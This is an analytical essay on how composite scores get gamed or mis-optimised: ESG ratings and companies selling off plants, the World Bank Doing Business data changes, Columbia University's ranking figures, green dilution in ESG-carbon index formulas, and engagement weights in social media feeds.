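Gaming requires intent, and most of these studies observe only what companies did. The most direct evidence of intent comes from interviews. Kiesel and Schnitzler cite one study of 18 Italian companies, which had mainly improved their disclosure, and another of 60 international companies, which often took symbolic steps to raise their ratings without changing much. They also cite research on Sustainalytics' ratings from 2011 to 2019, which found that when Sustainalytics gave certain criteria more weight, companies reported more on those criteria, but found no evidence that their conduct improved. This suggests that someone at the companies was reading the criteria.

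Ratings can also improve conduct. In a 2010 study that Kiesel and Schnitzler summarise, companies that received poor first ratings later improved their performance more than companies that received good ones.

The plant sales give mixed evidence of motive. Duchin and colleagues found that sellers were about 12 percentage points more likely to promote their environmental record in calls with investors after a sale. Sales in response to pressure were more common at companies with complicated structures and scattered owners, which are harder for outsiders to check. Both findings fit a deliberate effort to look greener. But sellers also became about 5 percentage points less likely to face action from the environmental regulator, compared with an average likelihood of 7 per cent. A company might sell a plant for that reason alone, with the better rating as a side effect.

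One of the researchers, Qiping Xu, describes the sales as perfectly legal and says that the rating agencies are doing what they can. *The Pollution Shell Game* (Moist, 2025), the university article that quotes her, goes further and concludes that no single actor is misbehaving. That seems too generous to a company that sells a plant, keeps buying its output and then tells investors about its environmental progress, though it is probably fair to many of the other actors. *Strategic Environmental Deception* (2026), a study of whether companies word their disclosures to obscure pollution, notes that researchers still know little about when the incentive to deceive is strong.

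The motive matters less to a rating agency than one might expect. An auditor would find nothing false in the sellers' figures, because the plant now belongs to someone else. To stop rewarding such sales, the agency would have to change what it counts.

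## What happened when countries and universities were ranked by composite scores?

Unlike in the ESG cases, the people who changed the figures in the World Bank's Doing Business index worked for the organisation that published it. The Bank issued the index from 2003 to 2019 to compare the rules that small and medium-sized companies face in different countries. According to the World Bank's *More about us*, the last edition covered 190 economies and 11 sets of indicators.

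Ten of these topics made up the overall score: starting a business, construction permits, electricity, property registration, credit, protection of minority investors, taxes, foreign trade, contract enforcement and insolvency. Each topic had a score out of 100 and a weight of one tenth. "Starting a Business", for example, measured the number of procedures, the time and the cost needed to set up a standard limited company, and the capital its owners had to pay in. A country that gained 10 points on this topic gained one point overall.

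### Reforming for the index

Governments took the ranking seriously, and the Bank encouraged them to. In 2017 Chinese officials complained repeatedly that 78th place did not reflect their reforms. The Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, said the method might need an update but urged them to make reforms that would raise their rank under the existing one. He told investigators from WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank had hired, that he gave every government the same answer. Their findings are in Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*.

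The Bank also sold governments advice, some of it on the conditions the indicators measured, so it earned money by helping countries do well on its own index. When Saudi Arabia was disappointed with its 2019 result, Bank staff worked to include Doing Business in the country's many advisory contracts.

Some of the reforms were real. Bank staff who travelled to Jordan to check its reforms found the data correct, and an internal audit of Azerbaijan's data confirmed the large majority of its reforms. These checks showed that the rules had changed, but not that running a company had become easier.

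*Ease of doing business*, a 2026 opinion piece in Mint, counts more than 9,700 state-level reforms in India over a decade. A new company can now register, enrol for tax and open a bank account within a week through one digital filing. But the courts have 50 million pending cases, roughly 80 per cent more than ten years ago. Doing Business gave contract enforcement and company registration the same weight, although a registration portal costs much less than a faster court system. A government that wanted a higher score would start with the portal. A government with no interest in the index might do the same, so it is hard to say how much of India's reform was a response to the ranking.

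### How China regained seven places

In October 2017, shortly before the 2018 edition came out, the draft ranked China 85th. China's score had improved, but countries ranked near it had improved more. At the time, the Bank was negotiating a capital increase with its shareholders, including China.

Machen and colleagues describe attempts to raise China's rank. Aides to World Bank president Jim Yong Kim asked staff to add Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have put China 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. Staff then considered using the better of Beijing and Shanghai on each measure instead of a weighted average of the two cities, but this would also have helped other countries with two cities in the data.

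Finally, a small group of Doing Business managers looked for individual data points that were open to "reasonable question" and that they could change with the "least damage" elsewhere. They chose three, in starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. On credit, the team had earlier declined to give China full marks for a law on secured loans, and now it raised the mark. The change was defensible because experts disagreed about the law's effect, and it moved no other country's score because no other country had the same law.

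China ranked 78th, the same as the year before. Its overall score had risen by nearly one point out of 100, and that rise made a difference of seven places. Because the ten topics were weighted equally, the three topics must have gained just under 10 points between them.

Staff made further changes in the 2020 edition:

| Country | What staff changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Added a point for legal rights and cut the time needed to comply with value added tax | Meant to lift it past Jordan to the top of the list of most improved countries |
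| United Arab Emirates | Changed the tax data to match, because its tax system was similar | No change in rank |
| Azerbaijan | Left out reforms on three topics | Lost nearly two points and its place on the list of most improved countries |

Bank officials also altered the formula. Simeon Djankov, a founder of Doing Business who directed the department in 2019, learned that a planned change to the minority investors indicator would lower Azerbaijan's score. He brought the change forward into that year's edition, which also lowered the scores of many other countries. Staff said the Bank's practice was never to announce and apply a new method in the same cycle, but nobody could find a written rule.

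### Targeting the index and altering the data

A government that simplifies company registration to gain points changes its rules, though perhaps not the ones most worth changing, while a manager who gives a country extra credit for an old law changes only its score. Machen and colleagues say they are not accusing any government official of misconduct, and they describe governments' interest in their ranks as legitimate.

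The three managers named in the findings responded differently. Kim said aides might have mistaken his wish to be informed for an instruction, and the investigators found no proof that he ordered an improper change. Djankov denied any role in revising the 2018 report and said he could not remember the email in which he praised the changes and approved publication. He defended leaving out Azerbaijan's reforms because he suspected its government of influencing the private-sector experts who supplied the data. Georgieva, who was running the International Monetary Fund when the findings came out, disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her own role, in a statement that Niepelt quotes in *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*. The IMF's board reviewed the matter that October and said it retained full confidence in her.

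The evidence that the data was changed is much stronger than the evidence about who wanted it changed. An earlier internal review by the Bank had identified the same alterations, but the account of who was responsible rests partly on interviews in which people contradicted each other. The investigators also had emails and building access records as evidence of Djankov's involvement.

Team members raised their concerns with the department's management only after Djankov had left. The Bank disclosed the irregularities in August 2020 and announced on 16 September 2021 that it would end the report. Romer, who had been responsible for the 2017 edition, writes in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that the affair confirmed his concern about how easily people could manipulate the country rankings.

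### Business Ready

Business Ready, the World Bank's replacement for Doing Business, has no overall score. It gives each economy one score for its regulations, one for the public services that help companies follow them, and one for how easily companies can follow the regulations and use those services in practice. It also scores ten topics, from business entry to insolvency. The Bank sorts economies into five groups of equal size on each of these 13 scores. Each score is still a composite, so a high result on one part of it can offset a low result on another.

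The scoring also separates benefits to companies from benefits to society. An indicator earns "firm flexibility" points if it affects the ease or cost of running a business, and "social benefits" points if it clearly helps, for example, workers, consumers or the environment. Restrictions on firing get no social benefits points, because they may protect people in formal jobs while harming job seekers.

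Several safeguards address what went wrong before. Three to five private-sector experts usually answer each questionnaire, and the World Bank generally uses the median, so a government that pressured one of five experts would usually gain little. Governments may also fill in the questionnaires, but their answers do not count towards the score. If those answers differ from the experts', the Bank asks the experts to review theirs, which leaves governments some influence. The Bank shares its meeting schedule and says officials can query data in meetings but cannot change it there. The rules are now written down, the data system keeps an audit trail, and outsiders can download the detailed data and reproduce the results.

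Reproducibility would not have revealed the changes to China's score, because recalculating a score from altered data gives the altered score. An audit trail is more useful if someone independent reads it. The Bank also still has a conflict of interest, because the department that produced Doing Business produces Business Ready, and the Bank still intends the results to support its advisory services.

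The World Bank's *Business Ready 2025* (2025), the second edition, was published in late December and draws on almost 5,000 experts and 58,000 companies in 101 economies. The average score was 66 for regulations, 54 for public services and 60 for ease in practice. The Bank concludes that countries find it harder to provide services than to pass laws. That is plausible, but the scores come from different questions, so 60 points on one may not represent as much progress as 60 on another.

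Staff had altered the data of four countries, and the edition includes only one of them, Azerbaijan. The World Bank's *Economies covered by B-READY* schedules China and Saudi Arabia for the 2026 edition and the United Arab Emirates for 2027. The safeguards will face a harder test when they apply to a large shareholder that cares about its rank.

Norman Loayza, who directs the group behind the project, told Reuters in an interview that ThePrint carried: "We actually don't even use the word rank in the report". Other people do. In January 2026 the head of the Philippines' anti-red-tape agency welcomed his country's place as 53rd of 101, according to The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report* (2026). An article on Senegal's result, Rewmi's *Climat Des Affaires*, puts Rwanda first in Africa with 67.94 points. This is the plain average of Rwanda's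 three main scores:

(72.54 + 59.81 + 71.47) / 3 = 67.94

Anyone can easily combine the World Bank's three scores into one number by weighting each by one third. The Bank charts this average against national income and productivity, and it summarises the world as 60 per cent "business ready", but it does not publish a ranking based on the average.

### Columbia's figures

U.S. News & World Report, an American publisher, has ranked universities for about 40 years, and for most of that time it relied heavily on figures from the universities themselves. In 2007, its formula gave a weight of 25 per cent to a survey of university leaders' opinions of other institutions and 20 per cent to retention and graduation rates (Peterson, 2007, *Criteria Rankings*).

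In September 2021 Columbia University in New York reached second place, its highest ever, tied with Harvard and MIT. Thaddeus (2022), a mathematics professor at Columbia, then checked the university's figures against other sources in *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking*. Two of the discrepancies were especially large:

| Component | Weight | Columbia's figure | Thaddeus's figure |
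|---|---|---|---|
| Share of non-medical faculty who work full-time | 1% | 96.5% | About 74.1% |
| Students per faculty member | 1% | 6 | Between 8 and 11 |

These two components could hardly have put Columbia in second place on their own. Thaddeus also found a discrepancy in class size, which had a weight of 8 per cent. Spending per student had the most weight of the disputed components, at 10 per cent, and was the hardest to check, because U.S. News rewarded universities for reporting higher spending on instruction but did not publish the amounts.

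In March 2022, Columbia defended its No. 2 rank (Byrne, 2022, *Columbia Claims It Deserves Its No. 2 Rank*). A few months later, Provost Mary Boyce announced that the university would submit no data that year while it reviewed its process, which she said Columbia had believed to be thorough (*Provost Mary Boyce's Statement Regarding U.S. News and World Report's Undergraduate Survey*). In September, Columbia acknowledged that some of its figures had been inaccurate, and U.S. News ranked it 18th.

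Columbia's fall of 16 places combines the loss of the false figures with the effect of submitting nothing for the new edition, so it doesn't show how much the false figures alone had raised its rank. Thaddeus didn't consider 18th place any more meaningful than second. In Fortune's *Columbia University ranking scandal raises questions* (2022), he calls it ridiculous to conclude that Columbia is worse than Cornell but better than Berkeley.

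The false figures also do not show that anyone intended to deceive. Gaming requires that someone knew the figures were false, and a university can reach a flattering number by applying a definition carelessly. Still, the errors Thaddeus found all favoured Columbia, which one would not expect from carelessness alone. In a second analysis, published in April 2022, Thaddeus accused Columbia of also misrepresenting its engineering programmes, focusing on students who took graduate courses remotely.

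### Withdrawals and a new formula

The law schools at Yale, Harvard and Georgetown stopped taking part in the separate law school ranking in 2022 because they thought its method conflicted with the principles of legal education and the profession, according to Georgetown University. Several medical schools and undergraduate colleges also withdrew. Columbia later left the university ranking, TIME reported.

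In 2023 U.S. News introduced a new formula for its university ranking and stopped taking most of its data from the universities. Kelchen (2023), in *Making Sense of Changes to the U.S. News Rankings Methodology*, confirms that this was mostly true. (Kelchen compiles a rival ranking for the *Washington Monthly* and says that he reads other rankings for their methods and ignores the positions of individual colleges.)

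The new formula put more weight on whether colleges help disadvantaged students get ahead, and it dropped class size and the share of faculty with the highest degree in their field. Universities can therefore no longer raise their scores by misreporting these figures or by actually teaching smaller classes. The 2025 edition used 17 measures for national universities, including the six-year graduation rate (weighted at 16 per cent) and first-year retention (5 per cent), according to Degreechoices. The 2026 edition kept the same weights. It made small changes, such as raising the minimum number of students needed to calculate some rates from 20 to 25, according to ConsumerAffairs' *US News releases 2026 college rankings with few changes*.

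False figures are easier to document than changes in how a university teaches or admits students. The Columbia case doesn't show whether such changes happen, because a university can report smaller classes than it has without changing anything else. Some schools hire consultants to help them rise, which suggests that they plan around the formula. Spivey Consulting (2020), an admissions consultancy, says that it works with a number of these schools and that substantial gains are very hard without a sophisticated knowledge of the rankings. The firm has a commercial interest in saying this because it sells that knowledge, and its clients may be improving their teaching, their paperwork or both.

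### Who could check the figures

For the World Bank's Doing Business ranking, outside experts supplied the information and Bank staff turned it into scores. The managers who changed China's score controlled the last step, and outsiders had little to check their judgement against. The changes were exposed only after complaints from inside the Bank and an inquiry that collected roughly five million documents.

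Universities supplied their own figures to U.S. News, and nobody audited them. But Columbia had reported some of the same facts elsewhere, and the figure of 74.1 per cent came from data it had given the US Department of Education. One mathematician could therefore check Columbia's figures from public sources, while checking the Bank's had taken a law firm with access to internal records.

The published formulas showed governments and universities where they could gain points, but U.S. News's definitions also allowed Thaddeus to work out what Columbia's student–faculty ratio should have been. Publishing a formula without its inputs helps institutions game a score more than it helps outsiders expose the gaming. For example, U.S. News withheld the underlying spending figures, so outsiders could not check what a university had claimed, although the university still knew what would raise its score.

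Using public data is a sensible response, but universities fill in the government's forms too. Columbia's figure in the government data was probably more accurate partly because its rank did not depend on it. Now that U.S. News uses such data, universities have a reason to distort what they report to the government. Campbell thought this kind of pressure had corrupted Chicago's vote count but had not affected its census.

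## What happens when a fund optimises ESG scores and carbon emissions together?

Some investment funds buy shares by formula. If the formula combines ESG scores with carbon emissions, the fund's portfolio can be more carbon-heavy than the market as a whole. This mis-optimisation can happen without anyone altering a figure.

### How a formula chooses the weights

A rule-based fund copies an index, which is a list of shares with a weight for each. In an ordinary index the weights follow market value, so a company that makes up 1 per cent of the market gets 1 per cent of the money. MSCI describes three usual ways to include ESG ratings: shift the weights towards better-rated companies, keep only the best-rated ones, or use an optimiser to find the best portfolio within set limits. People write the rules, but nobody at the fund then judges whether a particular company should be included.

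FTSE Russell's *FTSE ESG Low Carbon Select Indices* (2025) is the rulebook for one family of such indices. FTSE Russell first removes companies in certain businesses, such as tobacco makers. It then standardises each remaining company's ESG score and its carbon intensity, which is emissions divided by sales, and uses the resulting z-scores to adjust the company's market weight. Leaving out some further terms, the formula is

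new weight ∝ market weight × e^(n × ESG z-score) × e^(p × carbon z-score)

where n and p set the strength of each adjustment. Suppose n is 0.5 and p is −1, and a cement maker is one standard deviation above average on both measures. Its emissions multiply its weight by 0.37 and its ESG score multiplies it by 1.65, so it keeps 61 per cent of its original weight. A good ESG score has won back part of what the emissions cost it.

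Every September, a computer searches for the strengths that halve the index's carbon intensity and fossil fuel reserves and raise its average ESG score by 20 per cent, within limits on countries and industries. If no solution exists, the rules lower all the targets together, in steps of 2.5 per cent of their original values. The first step would change the carbon target from 50 to 48.75 per cent and the ESG target from 20 to 19.5 per cent.

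### The green dilution experiment

A cruder method is to weight each company by the average of its ESG and carbon scores. Noël Amenc, Felix Goltz and Antoine Naly measured how this affects a portfolio's carbon intensity in Scientific Beta's *Green Dilution* (2023). They used 1,470 large and medium-sized companies in developed countries and rebuilt every portfolio each December from 2013 to 2019.

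Weighted by market value, these companies emitted an average of 197 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per million dollars of revenue, counting their own operations and purchased energy. The researchers then built a "green benchmark" whose only goal was low carbon intensity. They ranked the companies from dirtiest to cleanest and weighted each in proportion to its rank, which cut the average by 78 per cent, to 44 tonnes.

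For the mixed portfolios they used 25 ESG scores on themes such as human rights and waste management, nine from MSCI, ten from Refinitiv and six from Moody's. They averaged each company's carbon rank with its rank on one or more of these scores, and weighted it by the average. They tried 78 combinations, never mixing raters, and measured how much of the benchmark's improvement each one lost:

green dilution = 1 − (mixed portfolio's carbon cut / green benchmark's carbon cut)

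For example, adding MSCI's waste management score gave a portfolio with 91 tonnes. Its cut was 197 − 91 = 106 tonnes, compared with 153 for the benchmark, so its dilution was 1 − 106/153, or about 31 per cent. A portfolio with 100 per cent dilution is no cleaner than the market, and one with more than that is dirtier. The researchers also calculated dilution from how steeply a share's weight falls as its carbon intensity rises, and averaged the two results.

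| Added to carbon intensity | Dilution by carbon intensity | Dilution by steepness of weights | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ESG score | 71% | 59% | 65% |
| All of one rater's environmental, social or governance scores | 104% | 90% | 97% |
| Combinations of two to ten scores | 115% | 100% | 107% |
| All portfolios | 99% | 85% | 92% |

Adding all of a rater's social scores, or all of its governance scores, always raised the portfolio's carbon intensity above the market's, with dilution between 102 and 125 per cent. No single score did this, although Refinitiv's score on the treatment of shareholders came close, with dilution of 88 per cent. A portfolio that combined carbon intensity with Refinitiv's three environmental scores was also dirtier than the market, at 222 tonnes compared with 197.

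### Why unrelated goals dilute each other

The ESG scores had little correlation with carbon intensity. MSCI's environmental scores had an average rank correlation of −0.24 with it, so better-rated companies tended to be slightly less carbon-intensive. For every other group of scores, the average was between 0 and 0.12. Raters consider many things besides carbon, and MSCI and Sustainalytics both told IPE, a pensions magazine, that carbon intensity affects their ratings only where it matters financially.

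The table shows the effect with four invented shares. Each share gets one point for low carbon intensity and one for a good ESG score, and the fund divides its money in proportion to the points. In the last column, the fund first drops the shares with poor ESG scores, then divides its money in proportion to the carbon points alone.

| Share | Carbon intensity | ESG score | Carbon only | Mixed | Screened |
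|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 20 | Good | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Retailer | 20 | Poor | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Cement maker | 420 | Good | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Steelmaker | 420 | Poor | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Portfolio's carbon intensity | | | 20 | 120 | 20 |

Equal amounts of all four shares would have a carbon intensity of 220. Using carbon alone cuts this by 200, but the mixed portfolio cuts it by only 100, so its dilution is 50 per cent. The goals don't conflict here, since one clean company and one dirty company have good ESG scores. But choosing companies by ESG score lowers carbon intensity no more than choosing them at random, because it splits the money equally between the clean bank and the dirty cement maker.

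The same arithmetic explains much of the real result. Because the researchers averaged ranks, a portfolio with one added score is exactly half the green benchmark and half a portfolio weighted by the ESG score alone. If the score is unrelated to carbon, that second half should be about as carbon-intensive as an index that holds equal amounts of every share. That index had 248 tonnes, more than the market's 197, because larger companies tended to emit less per dollar of revenue. The mixture should have about (44 + 248) / 2 = 146 tonnes, a dilution of 67 per cent. The actual dilution was 71 per cent. With three unrelated scores, the expected intensity is (44 + 3 × 248) / 4 = 197 tonnes, the same as the market's, so the whole carbon cut disappears.

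The headline figure of 92 per cent therefore needs two qualifications. Part of the loss comes from abandoning market weights, which had favoured cleaner companies. The average loss in carbon intensity falls from 99 to about 75 per cent when measured from the equal-weighted index. The average also includes portfolios in which carbon is only one of eleven ranks, and a goal with a weight of one eleventh can be expected to have little effect.

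Weighting shares by rank is also a crude way to pursue two goals. When the researchers used an optimiser, which can put more money into shares that do well on both, average dilution fell to 66 per cent. Optimised portfolios with a single added ESG score lost between 9 and 32 per cent of the carbon cut. A fund with a good optimiser and one ESG score may therefore lose far less than 92 per cent, but a loss of up to a third is still substantial for investors who mainly want to cut carbon.

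### Screening first

Using the same data, the researchers then tried first excluding the companies with the lowest ESG scores and then weighting the rest by carbon rank alone. Average dilution was 0.3 per cent when they excluded the worst 20 per cent of companies, 0.9 per cent when they excluded the worst 30 per cent, and still only about 1 per cent when they excluded half.

Excluding 20 to 30 per cent of companies also produced about the same average ESG score as mixing did, but the screened portfolios had about 44 tonnes of carbon per million dollars of revenue, compared with 196 for the mixed ones. This is better evidence against averaging than the 92 per cent figure, because both methods use the same information and reach similar ESG scores.

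Screening works because ESG scores are only weakly related to carbon emissions. Removing the bottom 30 per cent by ESG score excludes low-carbon and high-carbon companies in roughly equal proportion, which leaves plenty of low-carbon companies to choose from. The fund then sets all the weights by carbon ranking. A cement maker with an excellent ESG score can stay in the portfolio, but the score no longer increases its weight.

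The method assumes that the investor wants only a minimum standard on ESG. Once a company passes the screen, a better ESG score makes no difference, so an investor who wants to favour the very best employers would need a different method. Setting minimum standards is one of several ways to respect separate goals. Many pension funds already apply separate ESG and carbon filters, according to IPE.

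### When the goals conflict

Suppose the bank and the retailer had poor ESG scores, while the cement maker and the steelmaker had good ones. Mixing would give every share one point, so the portfolio would have a carbon intensity of 220 and the carbon goal would have no effect. Screening would be worse, because it would remove both clean companies before the fund looked at carbon, and the portfolio's intensity would be 420.

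Whether screening worked in the experiment therefore depended on the near-zero correlation. Before relying on screening, a fund should check that its own screen doesn't remove most of the clean companies, which could happen in a single country or industry even if not worldwide.

Raising ESG scores while cutting emissions is harder in the British market. Lesyk (2023), in *Sustainability in the UK*, found that mining and other basic materials companies had some of the highest ESG scores and also some of the highest emissions. The main difficulty, though, was that only 33 of the 115 companies had above-average ESG scores, and they came from a few industries. About three quarters of those 33 had below-average carbon intensity, much the same share as among all 115, so the two goals conflicted less across individual companies than the basic materials example suggests.

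Lesyk works for FTSE Russell and tested the company's own method of setting separate targets. In a simulation covering 2014 to 2022, the British index had 48 per cent lower emissions intensity than the ordinary one and a 14 per cent higher ESG score. But it held 62 companies instead of 130, and its ten largest holdings made up 70 per cent of the index instead of 41 per cent. Separate targets still involved a trade-off, but much of the loss shifted to diversification.

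The *Green Dilution* study cites this family of indices as an example of mixing, which is only partly fair. In FTSE Russell's formula, a good ESG score can offset high carbon emissions in a company's weight, and vice versa. But the index as a whole has to meet separate ESG and carbon targets, so a higher average ESG score can't make up for missing the carbon target.

Investors who also want high returns face another trade-off, because a fixed carbon limit can force a fund to pass up cheap shares. In *3D Investing*, Blitz, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared such limits with an optimiser that adds return, risk and sustainability together. The combined approach did slightly better in simulations covering 1989 to 2022. In one test, which used scores for companies' contribution to the UN's development goals, it beat the market by 0.49 per cent a year before costs, against 0.46 per cent for the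 fixed limit, and needed less trading.

There were large swings around the average, however. When oil and gas shares looked attractive, the optimiser bought them and the portfolio's carbon footprint rose. Blitz and colleagues, who work for the asset manager Robeco, accept that only a constraint can guarantee a given level of sustainability at all times. For an investor with a firm carbon commitment, that guarantee seems worth more than 0.03 per cent a year.

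### Independent evidence

Scientific Beta has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells ESG and climate indices, and the Singapore Exchange has owned a majority of it since 2020, according to Scientific Beta (2023). Amenc founded the company and Goltz directs its research. Still, the study reports results for each of the 78 combinations, so readers can see how much the baseline and the choice of portfolios matter. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment.

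The closest independent evidence comes from studies of real funds, and it is mixed. Raghunandan and Rajgopal's *Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?* (2022) compared American ESG funds with other funds from the same managers between 2010 and 2018. The ESG funds held companies with higher ESG scores but also higher emissions per unit of revenue.

Jin, Michaely and Wang (2025), in *How green is green?*, found almost the reverse. American ESG funds had 36 per cent lower emissions than their benchmark indices, but their ESG scores were less than 1 per cent better. The studies used different comparisons, which may explain some of the disagreement. Both findings fit the view that a portfolio's ESG scores are a poor guide to its emissions.

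Jin and colleagues also found that more than 90 per cent of the emissions cut came from avoiding some of the 25 largest emitters, which made up only about 2 per cent of holdings. This helps explain why averaging weakens a portfolio's carbon performance so much. Under rank weighting, a huge emitter with a top ESG score can still get about as much money as an average company, and a few such companies are enough to raise the portfolio's emissions substantially.

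### Cleaner portfolios and actual emissions

Even a portfolio that reaches 44 tonnes may not have reduced any emissions. If a fund sells its shares in a steelmaker to another investor, the fund's carbon intensity falls immediately, but the steelworks runs as before. The same problem arises when a company sells a polluting plant. Carbon intensity can also fall because revenue rises. If a cement maker doubles its prices and sells the same amount, its emissions per dollar of revenue halve, but its total emissions don't change.

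MSCI examined why its own ESG indices had become less carbon-intensive. It found that most of the improvement came from changes in the holdings and in the denominator of the carbon measure, rather than from companies emitting less.

Selling shares could still reduce emissions if so many investors sold that polluters had to pay more to raise money. Jin and colleagues doubt that the American funds have had much of this effect, because those funds' holdings differ so little from those of other funds. Portfolio carbon intensity is therefore a proxy objective too. The experiment shows how to protect it from the other scores in a formula, which achieves less than cutting emissions would.

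## What does a social media feed maximise?

A social media feed sorts posts by a composite score whose components are predictions. For each post it could show someone, the system estimates how likely that person is to like it, reply to it, share it or hide it. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + w(hide) × P(hide) + …

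Unwelcome actions such as hiding a post have negative weights. TikTok's version also includes the number of seconds a person will probably watch. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reproduces this version from leaked documents. Employees usually choose the weights using experiments with users, surveys and their own judgement.

Suppose the system has to rank a holiday photo and a provocative political post for one person. A like has a weight of 1, and a hide has a weight of −20.

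| | Like | Reply | Hide | Score if a reply weighs 2 | Score if a reply weighs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Political post | 8% | 4% | 0.4% | 0.08 | 0.40 |

The order of the two posts flips once the weight on replies passes 6, even though the posts and this person's opinion of them haven't changed. The score also counts furious and friendly replies the same.

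### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In late 2017, people were commenting on, liking and resharing Facebook posts less than before. That December the company drew up a plan to rank its News Feed by a new metric, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. It announced the metric in January 2018. The weights became public in 2021 through leaked internal documents. *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* quotes the Wall Street Journal's list:

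| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to how the people involved were connected. Before this adjustment, 20 angry faces earned as many points as 100 likes, and four significant comments earned more.

Since 2017, Facebook had given all emoji reactions, including "love" and "angry", five times the weight of a like. The company reasoned that a reaction showed the post had made a stronger emotional impression (Nieman Lab, 2021). Some employees were uneasy, and one warned that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague replied, "It's possible." The exchange appears in Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'*, an extract from the Washington Post's report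 on the documents.

Publishers and political parties noticed the 2018 change. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, warned that it was spreading divisive content and so encouraging people to produce it. Milli and colleagues also quote an internal document about research in the European Union, where political parties felt strongly that the new algorithm had forced them to "skew negative" in their posts. According to the document, this was leading them into more extreme policy positions. An outside report in 2019 found that articles on divisive topics such as abortion and guns had risen, and that "angry" was the dominant reaction on many pages. But Nieman Lab also mentions a 2017 report that found hyper-political publishers were already especially good at making readers angry before the change.

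The documents are good evidence of the weights, the staff's doubts and what the parties told Facebook. They record that in 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. This is a correlation across posts, but Milli and colleagues write that the high weight led to more such content. Their inference is plausible, because extra points for angry reactions raise the ranking of posts that attract them, but the correlation doesn't show how much more of this content people saw. The claim about policy positions is weaker, because it rests on what parties said about themselves, and a party has an obvious reason to blame an algorithm for its own tone.

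When the documents came out, Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed and that a ranking change was not their source. This is probably true, but Facebook's own employees had made a much narrower claim, that the weights favoured bad posts.

Facebook eventually cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, and engagement did not change, according to the brief summary in *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*. If so, the weight had been promoting low-quality posts without increasing engagement, which was its purpose. Or the cut may have changed the ranking very little, because posts that make people angry also attract comments, which still earned points.

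### How should a platform choose its weights?

Milli, Pierson and Garg suggest that designers compare user actions, such as clicks and likes, on three properties. Value-faithfulness is how much more likely a user is to take the action on a post they would value on reflection than on one they wouldn't. A like is more value-faithful than a click because people click on many things they turn out not to value. Noise is the error in predicting the action, which tends to be larger for rare actions because there is less data on them. Netflix came to rely more on viewing than on ratings, partly because ratings were scarcer. Strategy-robustness is how hard it is for creators to increase the action without improving their content. YouTube shifted emphasis from views towards likes and dislikes because clickbait titles could easily raise views.

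In their model, two creators compete for one user's attention, and one of them has made the more valuable item. The system's prediction for each action is

y = v + b + ξ + e

where v is the item's true value to the user, b is the user's tendency to take that action for other reasons, ξ is noise and e is the creator's effort at manipulation. The system ranks the two items by a weighted sum of these predictions, and the user is better off when the more valuable item comes first. The weights that make this most likely follow a simple rule:

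weight on an action ∝ value-faithfulness / variance of the noise

Suppose sharing separates good posts from bad ones three times as well as liking does, but predictions of sharing have six times the variance. A share should then get 3/6, or half, the weight of a like, even though sharing is the better sign of value.

Strategy-robustness does not appear in the rule for the user's best weights, because both creators find manipulation equally difficult and have the same amount to gain. They therefore put in equal effort, and the ranking is the same as if neither had tried. Each creator manipulates an action in proportion to its weight divided by the difficulty of manipulating it, and all of that effort is wasted. The best weights for creators therefore favour actions that are hard to manipulate.

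That last result assumes that manipulation leaves the item's value to the user unchanged. Milli and colleagues point out that it would fail if effort made the content better. It should also fail if effort makes the content worse, as the European parties described. If two parties both turn nastier, their relative positions in the feed may stay the same, but the user now reads two nasty posts. A platform therefore shouldn't use the model to justify ignoring manipulation.

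They tested the rule on a dataset of about 70 million links shared on Facebook. They treated the "love" reaction as the sign of true value and measured the value-faithfulness of the other reactions by their correlation with it. For each month of 2017, they ranked the links with at least 100,000 views, using weights estimated from the month before. Their rule produced more total value than Facebook's five-to-one weights. It also beat weights set by value-faithfulness alone, which would have been the best choice if the predictions had no noise.

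Counting love reactions as value is convenient, but people can love a false story. The top-ranked links also contained less misinformation and came from better websites, which is more persuasive because those measures came from fact-checkers and expert ratings rather than from reactions. However, the test gave every user the same ranking and could not show how publishers would respond to the new weights.

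### Engagement compared with what users say they want

An engagement score might still serve users well if they mostly engage with what they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; journal version 2025). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

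The table shows, in standard deviations, how the tweets the algorithm selected differed from the chronological ones. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets the algorithm selected were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. They made readers feel worse about the other side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). Labels from GPT-4, a language model, gave similar results for the content of the tweets.

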